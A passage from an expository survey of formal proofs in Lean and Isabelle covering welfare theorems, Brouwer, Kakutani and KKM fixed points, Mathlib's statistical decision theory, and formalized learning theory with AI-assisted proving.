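2. Everyone spends all their wealth. If Ann had money left over, some slightly different bundle would be better and still affordable.
3. A bundle that someone likes at least as much as their own costs at least as much. If it cost less, there would again be a better bundle nearby that they could afford.
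4. Adding up step 2 over all people gives Walras' law: the bundles people choose are worth exactly as much as the endowments and the firms' net output together.
5. Now suppose that a feasible alternative, with bundles X′ and plans Y′, makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Then

p·ΣX′ > p·ΣX = p·(ΣE + ΣY) ≥ p·(ΣE + ΣY′) ≥ p·ΣX′,

which is impossible, since it makes a number larger than itself.

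The strict inequality comes from steps 1 and 3, and the equality is Walras' law. The next inequality holds because firms maximize their profits, and the last holds because the alternative can't use more goods than exist. When Ann is indifferent to everything, step 3 fails because the empty bundle is as good to her as (½, ½) and costs less.

Kaliszyk and Parsert's formal version of Walras' law equates the total values of supply and demand. They describe the law as "supply equals demand", but the theorem holds even at prices where the quantities differ. Suppose wheat costs 2, wine costs 1, and there is one unit of each. Ann and Ben together want ¾ units of wheat and 1½ units of wine. The surplus wheat and the wine shortage are each worth ½, so the values cancel even though neither market clears.

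Other formal details differ from what an economist would expect. The paper describes the price vector as strictly positive, but the formal assumption is `Price > 0`, which allows some goods to be free. The theorem is therefore slightly stronger than the paper describes, since the last inequality needs only nonnegative prices. The printed model assumes finitely many people but not finitely many firms. Isabelle defines the sum over an infinite set as 0, so with infinitely many firms the theorem is still true but ignores production.

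The exchange economy's consumption set contains every vector, including those with negative amounts. With the utility function xy, Ann could then choose (−10, −10), which has a negative cost and gives utility 100, so the formal version of Ann and Ben's economy has no equilibrium. An easy fix is to define utility as the smaller of x and y whenever either is negative. Preferences are still locally non-satiated, the old equilibrium is restored, and the theorem applies. But anyone who uses the theorem for an ordinary economy has to notice the problem first. The third model in the AFP defines the consumption set separately, so users should check which definition a result assumes.

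### The Second Welfare Theorem

The Second Welfare Theorem, unlike the First, provides a way to choose among the efficient outcomes. Under suitable conditions, every Pareto optimal allocation is a competitive equilibrium after some redistribution of wealth. For example, a government that wants Ann to have (¾, ¾) and Ben (¼, ¼) can transfer half a unit of wine from Ben to Ann and let them trade at equal prices.

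The main difficulty is finding the prices, which the separation theorem provides. Take a Pareto optimal allocation, and let G be the set of total bundles that one could divide to make everyone strictly better off. The economy's actual total is not in G, or the allocation would not be Pareto optimal. If preferences are convex, so is G, and the separation theorem gives a hyperplane with G on one side and the actual total on the other. The coefficients of that hyperplane are the prices. At these prices, any bundle that someone prefers to their own must cost at least as much as their own. An equilibrium requires it to cost strictly more, which textbooks usually prove by also assuming that preferences are continuous and everyone has some wealth.

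The Second Welfare Theorem relies on convexity, although the First does not. Suppose that one person owns one unit each of wheat and wine and cares only about the larger of the two amounts. With nobody else in the economy and no production, keeping (1, 1) is Pareto optimal. But at any prices this person would rather sell the more expensive good and buy at least one more unit of the other, so no prices make (1, 1) an equilibrium.

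Kaliszyk and Parsert name this theorem as future work, and it looks quite feasible to formalize. Isabelle's analysis library has a separation theorem for convex sets, and Mathlib has one under the name Hahn–Banach. The AFP entry already contains one lemma the proof would use: when preferences are convex, the bundles strictly better than x form a convex set.

### Why existence needs a fixed point

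Both welfare theorems would be of little interest if equilibria rarely existed. Arnold's lecture course *Financial Economics* uses only separation of convex sets for the Second Welfare Theorem, but it introduces more mathematics, mainly a fixed-point theorem, to prove that equilibria exist.

Only relative prices matter, so we can scale prices to add up to 1. The price vectors then form a simplex, the same set as the probability vectors. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a simplex to itself has a fixed point. We apply it to a map that raises the price of each good i by its excess demand z_i(p), which is demand minus supply at prices p, whenever that is positive. The map leaves the other prices alone, then rescales all of them to add up to 1 again. If wheat costs ⅔ and wine ⅓, Ann and Ben want half a unit more wine than is available, so the new prices are 4/9 for wheat and 5/9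 for wine.

Suppose that p is a fixed point of this map. Then max(0, z_i(p)) = s·p_i for every good, where s is the total of all the increases. Multiplying by z_i(p) and adding over the goods gives

Σ max(0, z_i(p))·z_i(p) = s·Σ p_i z_i(p) = 0,

where the last step is Walras' law. No term on the left is negative, so all of them are zero and no good is in excess demand. Hence p is an equilibrium price vector.

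The difficulty is that excess demand may not be continuous. Ann and Ben's excess demand for wheat is 1/(2p₁) − 1, which grows without limit as the price of wheat falls to zero. The usual remedy is to cap how much anyone can demand and then show that the cap makes no difference at equilibrium. Demand can also jump when someone's wealth drops to zero, so many textbooks assume that everyone starts with some of every good.

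A different problem arises if people have several best bundles. Someone with utility x + y buys only the cheaper good, but if the prices are equal, any mixture is equally good, so demand is a set of bundles. Kakutani's theorem covers this case. It applies to a map F that assigns to each point of a compact convex set K a nonempty, closed, convex subset of K. F must also be upper hemicontinuous, which roughly means that every point of F(y) is close to some point of F(x) when y is near x. Under these conditions, some x belongs to F(x). HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* traces the idea from von Neumann's work in 1937, through Kakutani's simplification in 1941, to Arrow and Debreu.

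### From Scarf's theorem to Brouwer's

In *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, Yuwei Lyu and Kai Li prove Brouwer's theorem from a purely combinatorial result by Herbert Scarf, whose exposition of the subject was about computing equilibrium prices.

Scarf's theorem starts with a finite set of points, each with a color, and one ordering of the points for each color. A set of points σ and a set of colors C form a cell if, for every point y, the ordering for some color in C ranks y at or below every member of σ. A cell is a room if it has as many colors as points, and a door if it has one more color than points. A room is colorful if C is exactly the set of its points' colors. The theorem is that the number of colorful rooms is odd, so at least one exists.

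Lyu and Li prove this by counting, but it is easier to picture as a walk through a building. The walk has one fixed color, say red, and uses only doors whose points have all the door's colors except red. Exactly one of these doors leads outside, and each of the others joins two rooms. A colorful room has one such door, and any other room with such a door has exactly two. Someone who enters from outside can therefore keep leaving by the other door until they reach a colorful room. They must reach one, because the number of rooms is finite and the walk never returns to a room. Any other colorful rooms are paired as the two ends of other paths, so the number of colorful rooms is odd.

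Now let f be a continuous map from the simplex to itself, where points have n coordinates. The points in Scarf's theorem are the grid of simplex points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l. There is one color for each coordinate, and the ordering for color i compares the i-th coordinates. Each grid point x gets a color i for which f(x)_i ≥ x_i. Such an i exists because the coordinates of x and those of f(x) each add up to 1, so f can't lower all of them.

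Scarf's theorem gives a colorful room on every grid. Points in the same room differ by less than 2(n+1)/l in each coordinate, and coordinates whose colors are not in C are below (n+1)/l. Lyu and Li use finer and finer grids to pick a sequence of colorful rooms that have the same C and shrink to a point z. By continuity, f(z)_i ≥ z_i for every i in C, and the other coordinates of z are zero. The coordinates of z and f(z) each add up to 1, so f(z) = z.

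Of the development's 4,768 lines, 2,600 are for Scarf's theorem and 794 are for the step from there to Brouwer's. Most of the rest extend Brouwer's theorem to products of simplices (671 lines) and derive Nash's theorem from that (584 lines). The paper's version uses Lean 4.22, but the package page, *Game Theory Formalization in Lean*, listed Lean 4.35 in November 2026, so the package is now maintained.

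Brouwer's theorem also has proofs in Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq. According to the notes to LeanEval's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, a search of Mathlib for "Brouwer" found only logics and lattices named after Brouwer. LeanEval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* mentions a contribution that would add the theorem to Mathlib; that contribution was still open in June 2026. LeanEval's statement of Brouwer's theorem covers every compact convex set, while Lyu and Li's covers simplices, which are enough for prices.

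### Kakutani's theorem and the remaining gap

The Kakutani fixed-point theorem is not in Mathlib either, according to the notes to LeanEval's problem of that name. The benchmark gives a Lean statement with `sorry` in place of the proof and supplies its own definition of upper hemicontinuity. One of the submissions may well contain a proof, since Axiom Math's prover alone has solved 264 problems on Lean's leaderboard, but that would not put the theorem in a library.

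LeanEval suggests deriving it from Brouwer's theorem. The proof covers K with small balls, chooses a value of F for each ball, and averages these values to get an ordinary continuous function. By Brouwer's theorem, that function has a fixed point. As the balls shrink, some sequence of these fixed points converges to a point x that lies in F(x).

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kakutani theorem* omits the assumption that K is convex, and the theorem is false without it. For example, if K is {0, 1} and F sends each number to the other, F has no fixed point. A model that translated this entry faithfully into Lean would produce a statement that can't be proved. LeanEval includes convexity, but it requires F to be upper hemicontinuous on the whole space, not just on K. This extra requirement is harmless because K is closed, so a user can let F be empty outside it.

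Some existence proofs don't use Kakutani's theorem. *Hartman-Stampacchia theorem, Gale-Nikaido-Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems* (2026) notes that Debreu and Nikaidô used it but David Gale used the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz (KKM) lemma, which Bei and colleagues have already proved in Lean, along with Brouwer's theorem and a version of Scarf's. Their only completed market result is stable matching. The existence of market equilibria is still a target, as is competitive equilibrium with equal incomes, in which everyone has the same budget and so nobody envies a bundle they could have bought.

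The KKM lemma applies to closed sets C₁, …, C_n in the simplex, one for each coordinate. If every point p lies in some C_i for which p_i is positive, then some point lies in all the sets. To apply the lemma to prices, let C_i be the set of price vectors at which good i is not in excess demand. This set is closed if excess demand is continuous. By Walras' law, the values of the excess demands add up to zero, so at every price vector, at least one good with a positive price is not in excess demand. The lemma then implies that there are prices at which no good is in excess demand.

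When everyone has a single best bundle, the fixed-point part of the existence proof takes only a few lines in Bei and colleagues' library. Most of the work would be in the economics: defining demand, proving that it is continuous, and showing that the cap on demand makes no difference.

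## How far does Mathlib's measure-theoretic decision theory go?

Mathlib had no game theory when Morrison searched it in 2026, but it has the beginnings of a theory of individual decisions. By June 2026 it contained definitions of the main quantities of statistical decision theory, for both discrete and continuous problems, and proofs of the basic relations between them. Two important theorems were still on its to-do lists. It has much less on foundational results such as Savage's theorem.

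### Loss, risk and a noisy signal

Suppose a parameter θ is 0 or 1 and an agent can't observe it directly. The agent sees a signal that equals θ with probability 0.8, then guesses θ and loses 1 if the guess is wrong.

Mathlib's *Risk of an estimator* describes such a problem by a set of possible parameters and two other ingredients:

- The data-generating kernel P is a Markov kernel that gives the distribution of the data for each parameter. Here, P(1) gives probability 0.8 to the signal 1 and 0.2 to the signal 0.
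- The loss function ℓ gives a number ℓ(θ, y) from 0 to infinity, which measures how bad the estimate y is when the parameter is θ.

An estimator is another Markov kernel, κ, from data to estimates, so it may randomize. The composition κ∘P draws data from P(θ) and then an estimate from κ. With a prior π on the parameters, the main quantities are as follows.

| Quantity | Name in Mathlib | Formula |
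|---|---|---|
| Risk at θ | No separate name | R(θ, κ) = ∫ ℓ(θ, y) d(κ∘P)(θ)(y) |
| Average risk | `avgRisk` | ∫ R(θ, κ) dπ(θ) |
| Bayes risk | `bayesRisk` | Infimum of the average risk over all estimators κ |
| Minimax risk | `minimaxRisk` | Infimum over κ of the supremum over θ of R(θ, κ) |

In the example, let p be the prior probability that θ = 1. Always guessing 0 has average risk p, always guessing 1 has 1 − p, following the signal has 0.2, and doing the opposite has 0.8. Randomizing among these rules gives a weighted average of their risks, so the Bayes risk is min(p, 1 − p, 0.2). If p is 0.1, the agent should ignore the signal and always guess 0, because even after a signal of 1, the probability that θ = 1 is only 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.

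The minimax risk is 0.2. Following the signal has risk 0.2 whatever θ is. No estimator has a lower worst-case risk, because an estimator's worst-case risk is at least its average risk, which is at least 0.2 when p = ½.

The infimum in the Bayes risk must range over Markov kernels only. Mathlib's more general kernels can assign measures of any total mass, and a kernel that always assigns the zero measure has average risk 0. If the definition allowed this kernel, every Bayes risk would be 0, and the theorem that the Bayes risk is at most the minimax risk would be trivial.

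### What Mathlib proves about them

The argument for the lower bound of 0.2 works in general. Mathlib's *Basic properties of the risk of an estimator* includes a proof that the Bayes risk for any prior is at most the minimax risk. This inequality is often enough to find a minimax estimator. The standard method, described in TU Berlin's *Minimax Estimation*, is to guess the least favorable prior (the one with the highest Bayes risk), find the best estimator for it, and check that this estimator's worst-case risk equals the Bayes risk. In the example, every p from 0.2 to 0.8 is least favorable. An AI prover could carry out this method with the inequality already in Mathlib.

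Mathlib also has proofs of several other facts about the Bayes risk:

- It is at most the risk of the best fixed estimate, and the two are equal if the data carry no information about the parameter. In the example, this bound is min(p, 1 − p).
- If the loss never exceeds C, neither does the Bayes risk.
- Adding noise to the data can't lower it. If something flips the signal with probability 0.1, the signal is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the Bayes risk at p = ½ rises from 0.2 to 0.26.
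- Additional data can't raise it.

A Bayes estimator is an estimator that attains the Bayes risk. Mathlib's *Bayes estimator* connects this definition to the posterior, the distribution of the parameter given the data. Mathlib constructs posteriors with the disintegration theorem, which splits a joint distribution of two variables into the distribution of one and the conditional distribution of the other. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes the formalization of this theorem, which is part of about 10,000 lines of code on kernels.

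Let L(x, y) be the expected loss of the estimate y under the posterior after observing x. The average risk of an estimator is the average of L(x, y) over the data x and the estimates y it chooses. No estimator can have an expected loss at x below the infimum of L(x, y) over y, so the Bayes risk is at least the average of these infima. At p = 0.1 in the example, the infima are 0.08/0.26 for the signal 1 and 0.02/0.74 for the signal 0. These signals have probabilities 0.26 and 0.74, so the bound is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1, which equals the Bayes risk.

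Mathlib's proof of this bound assumes that the loss is measurable and the parameters form a standard Borel space, a technical condition that finite sets and the real line satisfy. Mathlib also includes a proof that an argmin estimator, which chooses a minimizer of L(x, y) for almost every x, attains the bound.

*Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory*, a Lean project of Degenne's, has further results in this area. It defines sample complexity as the smallest number of independent observations that brings the Bayes risk down to a given level. At p = ½ in the example, a second signal leaves the risk at 0.2, since it either agrees with the first or cancels it out. With three signals, the majority is wrong with probability 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104, so the sample complexity for a risk of 0.15 is 3.

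### Choosing the best estimate measurably

Using an argmin estimator requires a proof that it exists. Choosing the best estimate separately for each observation gives a function from data to estimates, but that function must also be measurable to be an estimator. According to Mathlib's to-do note, a general existence proof must wait until the library has measurable selection theorems.

Many problems don't need a measurable selection theorem. If there are finitely many estimates, the agent can number them and choose the first one with the lowest expected loss. This choice is measurable because it depends on finitely many comparisons between measurable functions. For squared error on the real line, the best estimate is the posterior mean (if the relevant integrals are finite), which has an explicit formula that is easy to prove measurable.

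The general case is harder because some of the sets involved may not be measurable. For example, the set of observations x for which some estimate y has expected loss L(x, y) below c is the projection onto the x-axis of the set of pairs (x, y) with L(x, y) < c. According to Almost Sure's *Proof of the Measurable Projection and Section Theorems* (2019), such a projection can fail to be measurable, even when the events are the Borel sets of the real line. It is measurable if the probability space is complete, meaning that every subset of an event of probability zero is also an event.

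Several theorems could fill the gap, including the measurable maximum theorem, which *A Recursive Domain- and Objective-Adaptive Frank-Wolfe Algorithm* (2026) uses. If L is measurable in x and continuous in y, and the available estimates form a compact set, then the lowest expected loss is a measurable function of x and a measurable choice of minimizer exists.

The Jankov–von Neumann theorem requires no continuity or compactness. As *Measurable Universality and Selection in Optimal Transport* (2026) explains, for a suitable set of pairs (x, y), it gives a function that sends each x occurring in a pair to some y paired with it. The function may not be Borel measurable, but for any given probability measure it agrees with a Borel function except on a set of probability zero. That is enough here because Mathlib's definition requires a minimizer only at almost every x.

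Sometimes no best estimate exists. For example, if an estimate y has loss 1/y and y can be any positive whole number, a larger y is always better. *Schrödinger bridge with transport relaxation* (2026) quotes a theorem of Bertsekas and Shreve for this case, by which one can choose, for any ε > 0, an estimate within ε of the infimum. With such estimators, one could show that the Bayes risk equals Mathlib's lower bound even where no estimator attains it.

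Parts of the necessary theory already exist in Lean. A reply to Salvi (2024), in *Lusin's theorem*, quotes Mathlib's results on analytic sets, a class that includes the projections of Borel sets. One is that any two disjoint analytic sets can be separated by a Borel set. *zetesis puremath*, one developer's collection of 114 theorems without `sorry`, adds the theorem that analytic sets are measurable up to sets of measure zero. Its summary mentions no selection theorem.

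An agent who minimizes average risk has no need to randomize, as IISc's *lecture 12* points out, and this can be proved without selection by using the randomization lemma. The lemma turns a randomized estimator into a function f(x, u) of the data and a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. The estimator's average risk is then the average, over u, of the average risks of the deterministic estimators f(·, u), so at least one of these has an average risk no higher than the randomized estimator's. Vandikas (2026) asked in *Randomization Lemma* whether Mathlib had this lemma, and Degenne replied in January 2026 that a version for Markov kernels was a pending contribution.

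### When the worst prior is as bad as the worst case

Mathlib's other to-do note is about the highest Bayes risk over all priors. The library has a proof that this risk is at most the minimax risk, and according to the note, the two are equal "in many cases".

The minimax risk can be larger than every Bayes risk. Suppose the parameter is a whole number, and the agent sees no data, names a whole number, and loses 1 if the parameter is larger. For any prior, the agent can name a number large enough to make the chance of losing as small as desired, so every Bayes risk is 0. But for any estimator, even a randomized one, some parameters are so large that the agent loses with probability as close to 1 as desired. The minimax risk is therefore 1.

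Equality can also fail if estimators can't randomize. In the signal example, if there is no signal, either fixed guess has a worst-case risk of 1. Guessing by coin toss lowers this to ½, which is also the Bayes risk at p = ½. The IISc lecture explains that randomized estimators form a convex set, which minimax theorems require.

Mathlib already has the main ingredient, Sion's minimax theorem. The theorem concerns a function f(x, y) on two convex sets, the first of them compact. If f is convex and continuous in x, and concave and continuous in y, then inf over x of sup over y of f equals sup over y of inf over x of f. Mathlib's *Formalization of Sion's version of the von Neumann minimax theorem* uses somewhat weaker assumptions. In September 2025 the theorem was not yet in the library. Meiburg (2025), in *Sion's Minimax*, had just proved it in Lean, then learned that Antoine Chambert-Loir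 and Anatole Dedecker already had a proof in another repository. Meiburg had searched for an existing proof earlier but hadn't found theirs.

To apply Sion's theorem, let x be the estimator, y the prior and f the average risk, which is linear in each. If there are finitely many parameters, signals and estimates, and the losses are finite, estimators are matrices of probabilities and form a compact set. Proving the equality should then take only modest work. In general, someone has to place the estimators in a topological vector space where they form a compact set and the risk is suitably continuous. Mathlib's kernels don't form a vector space themselves, because subtracting one measure from another can give negative values. In the number-naming game, compactness fails because the agent can name ever larger numbers.

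Both to-do notes were still in copies of the documentation that search engines had indexed by June 2026. Web searches in December 2026 found no later copy and no announcement that anyone had filled either gap, but someone may have done so.

Outside Mathlib, *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) reports a Lean proof of a more advanced minimax result, the local asymptotic minimax bound. This bound limits how well any sequence of estimators can do as the data grow, in the worst case over small changes to the parameter. The textbook proof needs two assumptions, about the continuity of the loss and the spread of the estimators, which the textbook mentions only at the start of the proof. The proof therefore supports a weaker theorem than the one stated in the textbook. The Lean version includes both assumptions as hypotheses.

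### Savage and Anscombe–Aumann

Statistical decision theory takes the prior and the loss function as given, whereas Savage's theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. An act, such as "£100 if it rains, nothing otherwise", is a function from states of the world to outcomes.

Suppose someone would rather bet on rain than on a lottery with 60 winning tickets out of 100, but would rather bet on a lottery with 70 winning tickets than on rain. Their probability of rain is then between 0.6 and 0.7. Savage's axioms make such comparisons consistent and guarantee enough events to make the comparisons as fine as necessary. By Savage's theorem, someone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks acts by expected utility.

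Mathlib's definition of probability doesn't quite fit Savage's theorem. Savage's probability is defined for every set of states and only has to be finitely additive, whereas Mathlib's measures are countably additive. A formalizer would have to either develop integrals for finitely additive probabilities or add a continuity axiom and so prove a different theorem.

Anscombe and Aumann's version is easier because its acts assign a lottery with known probabilities to each state. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's reasoning then gives one utility function per state, and the agent ranks acts by the sum. A further axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state where the outcome matters. The functions are then multiples of a single utility function u, plus constants. If they are 0.6u for rain and 0.4u for dry weather, the agent's probability of rain is 0.6. With finitely many states,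 this looks like a manageable extension of the AFP's von Neumann–Morgenstern proof.

A December 2026 search for formal proofs of Savage's theorem, limited to papers since 2025, found only work by Li and by Li and colleagues, neither of which proves the theorem. The search didn't cover Anscombe and Aumann by name, so it could more easily have missed a formal proof of their theorem.

### Continuous games and unbounded utilities

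The discrete core of *Game Theory in Lean4* does not cover general measurable games, in which strategies or private information can vary continuously. It also does not cover general probability distributions over infinite plays, though the library has some experimental modules on these.

Measurable selection also matters in games, where an equilibrium may exist for each state of the world but a strategy requires a measurable choice among these equilibria. Hellman and Levy (2019), in *Measurable Selection for Purely Atomic Games*, prove a selection theorem for state spaces that split into countable classes in a sufficiently regular way. They use it to find measurable equilibria in several kinds of Bayesian and stochastic games.

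Lean does have one deep theorem about infinite games. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2026) covers games in which two players alternate moves forever and the infinite sequence of moves determines the winner. It proves that one of the players has a winning strategy if the set of winning sequences is Borel. But these games have no chance moves, hidden information or numerical payoffs, so the theorem covers only a small part of what decision theory would need.

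A different problem is that expected utility can be undefined when utilities are unbounded in both directions. This happens if a coin decides whether an agent receives the St Petersburg prize or has to pay it. Mathlib's risk is always defined because losses can't be negative, but turning a utility into such a loss means subtracting it from an upper bound, so the utility must be bounded above. Savage's axioms avoid the problem because they imply that utility is bounded.

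### The Wakker–Debreu–Koopmans theorems

Li and colleagues' Lean work on additive utility concerns the related question of when the value of each attribute of an option can be measured on its own scale. The usual answer starts with a standard sequence. Suppose someone is indifferent between a salary of £30,000 with five hours of free time a day and £32,000 with four hours, and also between £32,000 with five hours and £35,000 with four. The raises from £30,000 to £32,000 and from £32,000 to £35,000 then have the same value to this person, since each makes up for the same lost hour. More steps of this kind give an evenly spaced scale, and halving the steps makes it finer.

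Li and colleagues formalize much of this construction, including the halving. But in Wakker's theorem, they assume without proof that the additive representation exists. In a companion development, they reduce this assumption to the hexagon condition across pairs of attributes, which ensures that the separate scales fit together. They also assume the hardest part of Debreu and Koopmans's theorem, which derives concave value functions from convex preferences.

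The additive model that they present as violating the hexagon condition actually satisfies it, as a proof in their own companion development confirms. In this model, a single standard sequence does leave gaps, just as the whole numbers never come close to ½. These gaps don't obstruct the textbook method, which keeps halving the steps.

Another of their models, which has three attributes, does violate the condition. It satisfies independence for each attribute separately, so that kind of independence isn't enough to guarantee the condition. Wakker's theorem also assumes tradeoff consistency, which requires comparisons like those between the two raises to have the same result everywhere. Wakker derives an additive representation from these assumptions, and every additive representation satisfies the hexagon condition, so the assumptions must imply the condition. The missing proof is long, and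 Li and colleagues expect it to take several months, but it needs no extra assumption about the agent.

Formalization exposed one mistake in Li and colleagues' uniqueness proof. An early version of a condition required the difference in value between two fixed options to equal any given difference. This fails even in a simple additive model with two attributes, so they corrected the condition by letting the two options vary.

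## How much learning theory has been formalized?

Statistical decision theory assumes that the agent knows how the data would be distributed for each value of the parameter. Learning theory drops this assumption and asks how well an agent can do with only a sample. Mathlib contains almost no learning theory. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, February 2026) found no statistics there except the decision-theory module. But since 2025, separate Lean projects have proved much of what a graduate course on statistical learning covers, mostly with AI help. Less of reinforcement learning and online learning has been formalized.

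### What a generalization bound says

A classifier's training error is its error rate on the data it was trained on, and its true error is its error rate on new data from the same source. A generalization bound is an upper limit on the gap between them.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of one fixed classifier on n independent examples differs from its true error by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). With 2,000 examples, this bound is 5% for ε = 0.030. But a learner chooses its classifier after seeing the data, and the one that looks best may have done well by chance. The simplest remedy is to add up the bounds for all k classifiers, which gives 2k·exp(−2nε²). For k = 1,000, this total is 5% when ε = √(ln(40,000)/4,000) ≈ 0.051. So if the chosen classifier gets 10% of the sample wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error is at most about 15%. With a million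 classifiers, ε would rise only to 0.066.

This sum is useless for an infinite class, such as all thresholds on a line. Much of learning theory consists of finding a better measure of a class's size than k.

### VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points but not the middle one. A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm reaches any desired accuracy with any desired confidence, given enough examples, whatever the distribution of the data. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that, under mild conditions, a class of yes/no classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

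*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), an early Lean result, proves that classifiers with a single threshold are PAC learnable. The most technical part was proving that an interval with the right probability exists, a step that textbooks skip or get wrong. For example, if half of the probability is on a single point, there may be no interval with probability exactly 0.1.

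The Formal Learning Theory Kernel, a Lean project, now has a proof of the fundamental theorem. The project has 354 theorems in about 21,500 lines and no `sorry`. An AI searched for the proofs under human guidance.

The standard proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary "ghost" sample. It bounds the probability that some classifier in the class makes many more errors on the ghost sample than on the real one. If the class is uncountable, the set of outcomes where this happens is a union of uncountably many events, so it may not be measurable. A 2024 paper by Krapp and Wirth avoided the problem by assuming a form of Borel measurability.

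*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that this assumption is stronger than necessary. Let A be a set of real numbers that is analytic but not Borel, and let the class contain the classifier that always answers no and, for each a in A, the classifier that answers yes only at a. If the right answer is always no and each sample has one point, the bad event is that the ghost point is in A and differs from the real one. This event is not Borel, but it is measurable once the probability space is completed, which is all the proof needs. The stronger assumption therefore excludes a very easy case, since the class has VC dimension 1.

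*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) handles nonmeasurable bad events with outer measure, which assigns a size to every set. Its 4,500 lines of Lean include a bound for classifiers with more than two labels. If some classifier in the class has true error L, the learner's error is at most L + 12√(LΓ) + 20Γ, where Γ shrinks as the data grow. For Γ = 0.0001, the learner's error exceeds L by at most 0.002 when L is 0 and by at most 0.04 when L is 0.1.

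### Rademacher complexity and Dudley's integral

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels. If a class can fit coin flips, a low training error is little evidence that it will predict new examples well. In 2025, Sho Sonoda's team published FoML, a Lean library that uses this measure to prove generalization bounds. It includes McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that no single example can change much. According to Zhang, the team wrote a special proof to avoid conditional expectation.

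In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026; a different Zhang) consider FoML's bounds loose because the bounds control the whole class at once, including classifiers far from the best one. The paper's sharper method needed two tools that Mathlib lacked.

One is Gaussian Lipschitz concentration. If X is a vector of independent standard normal variables and f changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, then f(X) differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2L²). For example, a vector of 10,000 such variables has an average length of about 100. Length has L = 1, so it differs from its average by 3 or more with probability at most 2.3%. The bound is the same in any dimension.

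The other tool is Dudley's theorem, which lets us count nearly identical functions as one. The covering number N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class. Suppose each function t in the class has a random error X_t, and the difference between two errors has tails no heavier than a normal distribution whose standard deviation is σ times the distance between the functions. Under some technical conditions, Dudley's theorem states that

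E[sup X_t] ≤ 12√2·σ ∫₀ᴰ √(ln N(ε)) dε,

where D is the diameter of the class. The proof approximates each function by members of finer and finer finite sets, and bounds the error added at each stage. FoML also has a version of Dudley's integral, as *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) mentions, but Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers a more general family of random processes.

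The project has about 30,000 lines and took about 500 hours of supervised work. People planned the proofs, and the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, wrote them. The agent proved about 15% of the declarations alone, and for another 40% it needed a complete informal proof. Stronger models have come out since, so an agent could probably do more now.

Several rounds of AI review missed three false statements. In one, the agent used a rectangle as an upper bound for an integral, which can fail if the function isn't monotone. These statements could not be proved in Lean, so the agent kept returning `sorry` and proposing larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues recommend rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

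Two of their printed Lean statements also need care. One defines metric entropy as the logarithm of the covering number, but returns 0 if no finite number of balls covers the class, so the largest classes appear to be the simplest. Dudley's theorem is safe because it assumes that finitely many balls suffice, but a new theorem that used the definition without this assumption could be badly wrong.

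The other problem is more serious. Their theorem on linear regression is meant to show that the squared error of least squares is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), where r is the rank of the data matrix. In the Lean version, C₁ and C₂ are quantified after n, the data and the estimator, so they can depend on all of these. Any estimator with finite errors then satisfies the statement with C₂ = 1 and a large enough C₁. The printed theorem therefore doesn't establish how fast the error falls as n grows. The more general bounds behind it have explicit constants, so it should be easy to give this theorem explicit constants too.

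Rocq has less of this theory. Reynald Affeldt's team formalized the Markov, Chebyshev and Chernoff inequalities in 2025 and used them to bound the error in estimating a probability from repeated yes/no trials. An older system by Bagnall and Stewart proves generalization bounds for particular trained models.

### Large-sample statistics

Asymptotic statistics describes how estimators behave as the sample grows without limit. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* reports Lean proofs of five central theorems from van der Vaart's textbook. One is local asymptotic normality, meaning that the log-likelihood near the true parameter increasingly resembles that of a normal distribution.

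A manager agent assigned the work to seven kinds of specialist agent. One specialist wrote the theorem statements with `sorry` in place of proofs, and others filled in the proofs without being allowed to change the statements. The main risk, as in Garg's project, was that an agent would assume a step it should have proved. An auditor agent therefore had to match each assumption to a passage in the textbook or justify it as something Lean requires. If it could do neither, it had to remove the assumption or ask a person.

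One justified addition is to a definition that requires a certain integral to shrink quickly. The formal version also requires the integral to exist. Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so an infinite error would otherwise have satisfied the definition.

Coretto formalized five classical results and traced 32 mathematical assumptions to their sources. The sources stated 22 and left 9 implicit. The remaining assumption revealed a gap in a standard proof that maximum likelihood estimates are asymptotically normal. The proof applies the law of large numbers at a parameter value that depends on the data, but the law covers only fixed values. For example, if we draw random numbers between 0 and 1, the share that falls in any fixed finite set tends to 0, but the set of all draws so far always contains 100% of them. The known repair is to show that the law holds uniformly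 over the parameter values.

StatLean, a general statistics library from 2026, includes limit theorems and conformal prediction, a method for attaching error guarantees to predictions. Coretto counted 44 axioms in it, mostly standard results assumed without proof, so it is worth running `#print axioms` to see which of them a theorem depends on before building on it.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) shows how an AI system can use such libraries. The system searches FoML and StatLean for existing results before it formalizes a paper, and it submits any repair that would change a main claim to the author for approval. In one paper on treatment effects, five of seven results were false as printed. The final versions of all seven have Lean proofs that use only the standard axioms.

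### Exchangeable sequences

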